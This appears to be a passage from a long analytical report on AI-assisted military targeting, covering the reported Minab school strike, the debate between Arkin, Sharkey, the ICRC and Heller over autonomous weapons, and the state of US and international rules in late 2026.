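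In March, the Pentagon began investigating the strike on a school in Iran and interviewed service members involved, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

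The most serious allegation about the cause of the Minab school strike is that senior American commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays this allegation from CNN, but Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the matter. The evidence about AI is also second-hand. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus told a conference that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the investigation.

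| Question | Best-supported answer | Alleged or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| What hit the school? | An American missile | The US has not directly accepted responsibility |
| Was the building the target? | The UN mission concluded that it was | The US rejects the mission's report |
| Why did it become a target? | It had been inside the base until 2013–2016 | Commanders may have used an outdated record and bypassed warnings |
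| What did AI do? | Maven reportedly supported almost all US strikes in the war | Maven may have recommended the site |
| Who made the final decision? | No published finding | Petraeus believes a person did |

An outdated record would explain the strike even if image recognition had not failed. If Maven took the location from that record and recommended it, and an officer checked the recommendation against the same record, both would have made the same mistake. A recent satellite image could have shown the officer the wall and given him a reason to ask what the building was now being used for.

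If both allegations are true, people accepted a wrong recommendation and also rejected a correct warning, so the case belongs in two boxes of the table of outcomes. The warning could have been just an old date on a file. It would then be incomplete to call the strike only an AI error or only a human error.

The speed of the campaign cannot be the whole explanation, because the wall had been there for at least nine years and somebody could have corrected the record long before the war. But an army that plans to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day needs accurate records beforehand, because its staff will have little time to find errors once the attack begins.

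Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help because software can compare every target record with recent images and flag sites where a wall or playground has appeared, which a small staff could not do for thousands of sites. But if CNN's report is correct, commanders already had warnings that their intelligence was old. More warnings will help only if someone has to investigate each one before the strike can go ahead.

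## Which targeting judgements to delegate

Armed forces delegated targeting judgements long before they had AI. A pilot trusts an analyst's account of what a building is for, and a ship's gunner trusts the speed shown on a radar screen. The dispute over autonomous weapons is about how many of these judgements software should take over, and whether it should ever choose when to fire at a person.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

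The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Some of his evidence comes from a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

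In 2009 Arkin published a design for an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a weapon's targeting software and its trigger. It blocks every attack unless a specific order or rule authorises it and no prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, applies. Such a program would apply the same rules every time, regardless of what had just happened to the unit. But it depends on the weapon's recognition software to label targets correctly. If that software labels a clinic "barracks", the governor will apply no prohibition and will let an authorised attack go ahead.

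Trabucco and Heller list six reasons why Arkin expects machines to do better than human soldiers. Most of them are reasons to use better equipment or to keep people away from danger, and an army can do both while a person still decides when to fire.

| Arkin's reason | Does software have to decide when to fire? |
|---|---|
| No instinct for self-preservation | No, an operator far from the danger can also wait |
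| Better sensors | No, a person can use the same sensors |
| No fear, anger or exhaustion | Partly, since distance removes much of the fear but not the anger or exhaustion |
| No habit of fitting new facts to an expected story | Partly, since software could also just challenge the person's story |
| Faster use of more sources | Yes, when there are only seconds to act |
| Honest reports of soldiers' violations | No, a camera can record them |

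Software can have expectations too, in the form of the prior probabilities that developers give an inverse-planning program.

Jamming is another reason for autonomy. Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS in 2025 that software that guides Ukrainian drones without a radio link had raised their hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A person usually picks the target before the link fails, so the software takes over only the flying.

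### Real soldiers and future machines

Trabucco and Heller complain that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and thinks calmly. Real soldiers are often hot, tired and afraid. A tank gunner has to work the gun and listen to his commander while identifying vehicles, which leaves him less attention for each task. He also expects to meet the enemy, so he tends to notice whatever makes an unknown vehicle look hostile. According to research that Trabucco and Heller cite, human cognitive errors cause 80 to 85 percent of accidents such as friendly fire.

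One proposal is for researchers to list the mental tasks needed to obey each legal rule. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task, estimate how much each could improve, and work out which does better in which situations. In one example, a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, an observer must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it carries supplies for civilian building work.

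Small errors add up over a chain like this. If an observer gets each of the four tasks right 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, he gets all four right only 81 percent of the time. To get all four right for the truck 95 percent of the time, he would need to get each one right nearly 99 percent of the time.

The last task also differs from the others because cement for a clinic looks the same as cement for a bunker, so neither a gunner nor a camera can tell who will use it. Another of their examples, women cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before, depends more on eyesight. A machine with a sharp image might well do better in that case than a tired, frightened soldier who mistakes the sickles for rifles.

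Trabucco and Heller's comparison is uneven because it sets the measured failings of today's soldiers against the expected abilities of future machines. An army choosing a weapon needs to compare an existing machine with a real soldier in the same situation, and also with a soldier who can see the machine's output.

### Sharkey and the ICRC on civilians

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, gives three reasons for doubting that machines can tell who is a lawful target. He argues that their sensors can detect a human but reveal little else, that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that machines lack the common sense needed on a battlefield.

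Progress has weakened all three reasons. Software can now match faces, locate raised arms and answer questions about what people in a written story believe. It learns from examples, so nobody has to define a civilian for it. But it needs correctly labelled examples of civilians and fighters who look alike, and armies have few of these. Common sense has improved most in text, but the AI models tested in 2026 were still well behind people at working out intentions from video. Sharkey's doubts are therefore still reasonable for many weapons an army could field now, though the limits behind them no longer look permanent.

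The ICRC opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people. It says that protecting civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters calls for "conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments by humans" in each attack. Trabucco and Heller reply that this assumes that machines will never be able to comply with the law and that soldiers reliably do. They point out that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghan war.

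The ICRC's proposal can be defended without either assumption. Regulators require evidence that a new medicine works before a company can sell it, and a lack of proof that it will never work is not enough. The ICRC could ask for the same kind of evidence about a weapon that targets people. Trabucco and Heller could fairly answer that nobody requires soldiers to pass such a test before going to war. The disagreement is then about who should bear the burden of proof until the comparison has been made.

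### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

Some critics would oppose machines that kill people no matter how accurate the machines became. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision to kill. He wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time.

Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything. It follows targeting rules that people gave it, so the decision to kill belongs to whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack. Heyns's supporters can answer that this person chose a category, perhaps months earlier, and never thought about the individual who died. Heller thinks such arguments rest on an outdated picture of war, in which most killing happens face to face.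 A howitzer crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider each victim either.

The howitzer is a good counterexample, but an officer did at least consider where and when that attack would happen. A weapon that roams for days and selects people to attack by how they appear to its sensors is further from any human decision. The dignity argument is strongest against such weapons and weak against a gun that shoots down missiles.

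Banning machines to protect dignity could also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine would kill five. Trabucco and Heller do not consider it ethical to ban the machine in that case, because the ban would mean choosing more deaths so that humans do the killing. A civilian who did not know which would attack would presumably prefer the machine. Defenders of dignity can reply that states ban torture even where it might save lives, so they already accept that some methods are wrong whatever the results.

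An army could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a person to decide on every attack and letting software veto one, for example when it detects a child. The army would still benefit from the software's more accurate detection. The enemy might learn to trigger the veto, and some lawful attacks would fail, but a wrongful veto can usually be corrected, unlike a wrongful killing.

People also want human judgement so that somebody is answerable for mistakes. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) lists four purposes behind the demand for it: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. More accurate software improves safety but not necessarily the other three. Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem of responsibility. Human decisions do not guarantee responsibility either. The inspector general's review of the Kabul strike, for example,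 found no violation of the law of war.

The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that democratic governments may find it easier to start wars if machines reduce deaths among soldiers and civilians. He adds that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect, so this is more an argument against modern warfare than against autonomy.

### Fear, anger and compassion in the person who decides

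An observer's own emotions are separate from the emotions he tries to read in a face. In the Dutch experiment with plastic bullets, fear led police officers to shoot more surrendering suspects. An operator at a distant desk is in no such danger, so remote control removes much of this fear without giving software the decision, though it doesn't remove other emotions, such as anger about a friend's recent death.

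A network trained on soldiers' past decisions to shoot will copy the low threshold for shooting of those who were afraid, even though software feels no fear.

Compassion can also stop a killing. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Supporters of human control can cite his intervention, but supporters of machines can reply that the killers were human too. Arkin's governor might have prevented a weapon from taking part, but a weapon built to obey whoever commanded it would have killed the villagers.

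Heller makes three arguments against relying on compassion: the law does not require it, anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion can itself lead to bad results. But the law sets only a minimum, and compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully kill.

Heller's claim that the harm outweighs the good is hard to test, because killings in anger leave bodies and sometimes lead to investigations, while a soldier's decision not to shoot usually leaves no record. His last argument is easier to accept, since a man who is spared may later kill someone.

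### The naked soldier and the girl with the goats

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to fire. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot a man running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

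Both men in these stories were correctly recognised as enemy soldiers, and the law allowed their enemies to shoot them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use such cases to show that software might identify a lawful target correctly and still miss a reason not to attack. Its developers cannot list every such reason in advance. If they forbade attacks on men in baths, for example, the rule would not cover a soldier enjoying the sunshine.

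Wood and Rebera go further and argue that nobody can codify this sensitivity, because otherwise programmers would already have put it into the software. This argument is weak for systems that learn from examples. Nobody can write down how to recognise a face either, and software now does it better than most people. A model could probably learn which scenes make soldiers pause, though an army would have to want its weapons to hesitate in those scenes. Graves's story also shows how unreliable mercy is, since the German died because a sergeant happened to be nearby.

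Paul Scharre describes a harder case in *Army of None*. In 2004 he was in a small American sniper team hidden on a mountain near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. A girl of about five or six walked in a long loop around them with a few goats. They heard what they later realised was her radio. She was reporting their position to the Taliban, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre writes that when the team later discussed what to do in a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting a child.

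| | What the observer must recognise | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing soldier | He belongs to the enemy's forces | Whether to kill a man who is harmless at this moment |
| Girl with the goats | She is passing on the team's position | Whether to kill a child, seize her or move away |

Scharre believes that the law permitted the team to kill her, and that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly would have done so. Under the ICRC's guidance, which makes no exception for age, giving tactical information to attackers can count as direct participation in hostilities. But the guidance also says that soldiers should use no more force than they need, a limit that some states dispute, and the team might have been able to capture her or to leave.

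The robot would have killed the girl only if its makers had programmed it to attack everyone it was legally permitted to attack. They could forbid it to shoot small children and use a detector to estimate her size, but the Taliban might then send more children to scout. Even if the robot recognised her correctly, a commander would still have to decide how to weigh that risk against her life.

### Search, identification, intent, legal status and the decision

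An army can delegate one targeting judgement to software without delegating the rest. The table shows the results of four tests for each judgement: how accurate software is, how much harm an error does, how much time there is to check, and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Judgement | Measured accuracy of software | Cost of an error | Time usually available | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
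| Search | Covers far more imagery than people can, often with many false detections | Low if someone checks, high if it misses civilians | Hours or days | Yes |
| Identification | Excellent for good face photographs, poor from a distance | A wrong name may stay on a list for years | Days before a raid, seconds at a checkpoint | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Intent | Few tests with confirmed answers from war | An innocent death or a successful ambush | Seconds to days | Yes, while the observer waits |
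| Legal status | Almost no tests | An unlawful attack | Hours for a building, seconds for a surrender | Yes, until the attack |
| Decision to attack | No agreed right answer to test against | Deaths, on one side or the other | Seconds to months | Only if someone can call the weapon off |

Search and identification pass most of these tests when an army has time to check the results. Even perfect recognition would not resolve the questions Orwell and Scharre faced in deciding whether to attack.

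Although the table lists the judgements separately, each relies on the ones before it. Davidovic argues that an army can leave the final decision to a human without that decision involving any judgement. She is concerned about large language model agents, which plan their own steps and use tools to carry them out. In her example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent compares the sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and reports which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage.

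When it combines the data, the agent decides which sensors to trust, which conflicts in the data matter and when it has enough to stop looking. It might also have a record of a similar pattern that came before an ambush, and so treat the present case as more dangerous. A commander who then approves an attack on another truck makes the last decision, but the agent's earlier choices explain why that truck was hit. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement should be a key part of any such explanation. She concludes that armies cannot meet this standard if such agents combine the data.

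She considers the reply that developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, and answers that their decisions are too far from the outcome. Human supervisors could watch the agent at work, but she thinks they would need other AI tools to keep up. She rejects an outright ban as unrealistic.

Human intelligence staff already do most of the work of targeting, which raises some of the same worries Davidovic has about AI agents. A pilot's final decision may be nearly as empty as that of a commander who relies on agents. The difference is that the pilot's superiors can ask an analyst why he ignored a report, and punish him if he was careless. Davidovic also offers no measurements of how commanders behave with such agents, and says it is unclear how far armies have got in using them for targeting. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 plans to use agents for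 everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks.

An army could keep more human judgement by having the agent show which reports it rejected and what would change its answer. But reading this takes time, and speed is the main reason to use the agent.

### Missiles at sea, vehicles at a front, people in a town

The case for delegating the decision to fire depends heavily on where the weapon is. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real threat, *W* the harm done by attacking wrongly and *M* the harm done by wrongly holding fire. The expected harm of attacking is (1 − *p*)*W* and that of holding fire is *pM*, so attacking does less harm only if

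*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose that failing to fire at a missile would kill 20 sailors on average, and a mistaken shot would hit only birds. *W* is then close to zero, and the ship should fire on slight evidence. If a mistaken shot would instead hit an airliner with 200 people on board, the ship should fire only if the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 200/220, or about 91 percent.

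Suppose a man near a town may be laying a bomb that would kill two people, and a mistaken strike would kill him and three others. If the strike is the only way to stop the bomb, the probability that he is laying one has to exceed 4/6, or 67 percent. If a patrol would find the bomb nine times out of ten, *M* falls from 2 to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 95 percent. An 80 percent probability would exceed the first threshold but not the second, so the decision depends on whether anyone can send the patrol.

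The law does not let an attacker shoot at someone just because shooting has the lower expected harm. But this calculation shows why the same recognition software could be acceptable to use on a ship and reckless to use in a town.

| | Missiles at sea | Vehicles at a front | People in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software must recognise | Speed, course and radar signature | A type of vehicle and its side | Membership, conduct or intent |
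| Main risk of error | Friendly or civilian aircraft | Ambulances, fleeing civilians, own vehicles | Civilians who look like fighters |
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes, or less if jamming starts | Often hours |
| Chance to undo or wait | Almost none once the missile is close | The drone can sometimes turn away | The observer can often keep watching |

A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. Many navies therefore use guns such as the American Phalanx, which can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person.

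These guns still sometimes fire at the wrong target. In February 1991 a Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoys that the battleship Missouri had launched, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The Patriot batteries that killed allied pilots in 2003 were also meant to stop missiles, but they were operating among many friendly aircraft. "Missile defence" is therefore too broad a category to delegate in full. A commander can leave a gun in automatic mode on an empty sea and switch it off when aircraft are near.

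Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that runs down with tiredness and too many decisions. In their example, a commander can manage the threats she faces now but could not if the enemy opened another front. She might then let a system deal with incoming missiles and drones and keep her own attention for decisions about people. They say that if nobody understands how the system reaches its results, she should use it only when the alternatives are worse.

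The advice makes sense, but it requires a tired commander to judge how tired she is. People are often poor judges of their own reliability, as the test with blurred faces showed. Wood and Rebera accept that this assessment is highly subjective, and they want superiors to withhold the system from commanders who cannot assess themselves. A limit set before the battle, such as a maximum number of decisions an hour, would depend less on the commander's self-knowledge.

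A tank at the front may belong to either side. Russia and Ukraine have both used the same Soviet designs, and both use ordinary vans. An operator has a fair idea of what a weapon will hit if it attacks only tanks, inside a small area, for half an hour, but not if it attacks "vehicles" across a whole district.

A software error can also affect many weapons at once. If one gunner cannot tell an ambulance from an army truck, others may still spare the ambulance, but a fault in a program will be in every weapon that runs the same version until someone notices and corrects it. An enemy who discovers the fault could exploit it.

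In a town, the judgement is usually about a person's membership or intent, where the evidence for software is weakest. Soldiers there also have time to wait more often, so the need for speed gives the least reason to delegate. But a soldier already under fire may have no more time to decide than a ship's crew.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that they undergo realistic testing. It does not require a person to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, who was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive when it came out and later worked on the experiment with West Point cadets, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

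The American directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It exempts some, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects, not people. American policy thus already treats defence against missiles differently from attacks on people.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite risked weakening safeguards, which would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that enemies might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons that had been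 rushed into service.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, so a revision may since have replaced the 2023 wording. Tan adds that some American weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps a person involved. New orders could remove the person from those weapons' operation without any change to the hardware.

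Congress may itself define appropriate human judgement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill under which operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets, which could help investigators after a strike like the one at Minab. The Senate's defence bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not specify what that judgement would involve. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

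International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. The negotiators' latest draft, as Davidovic quotes it, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. She reports growing agreement that people can exercise this judgement before they deploy a weapon, which does not rule out lethal autonomous weapons.

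On 21 November 2026, a conference of the parties in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted new law, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a report in The Guardian. Russia objected, and the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026).

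Russia has long held that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary principles, and Bot Mutiny reported before the conference that Washington, too, was trying to block binding rules. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that Australia's allies use several such formulas, so coalition partners could fight together under different standards.

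China has supported a ban, but on a narrow class of weapons that few armies would want. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect.

The ICRC's 2021 proposal is stricter and would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could be used only away from civilians and within limits on area, duration and scale, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. The ICRC has no power to make law, so states would have to adopt these rules in a treaty.

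The texts differ most over weapons that hunt people.

| Text | Gun that shoots down missiles at sea | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that hunts people in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Allowed, often without senior review | Allowed after senior review | No specific ban, but needs senior review and must comply with the law of war |
| UN draft | Allowed with human judgement and control | Allowed with human judgement and control | No general ban, but must be able to comply with the law |
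| China's 2022 paper | Allowed if people can stop it | Allowed if people can stop it | Allowed if people can stop it |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Banned |

The Pentagon is organising for wider use of autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).
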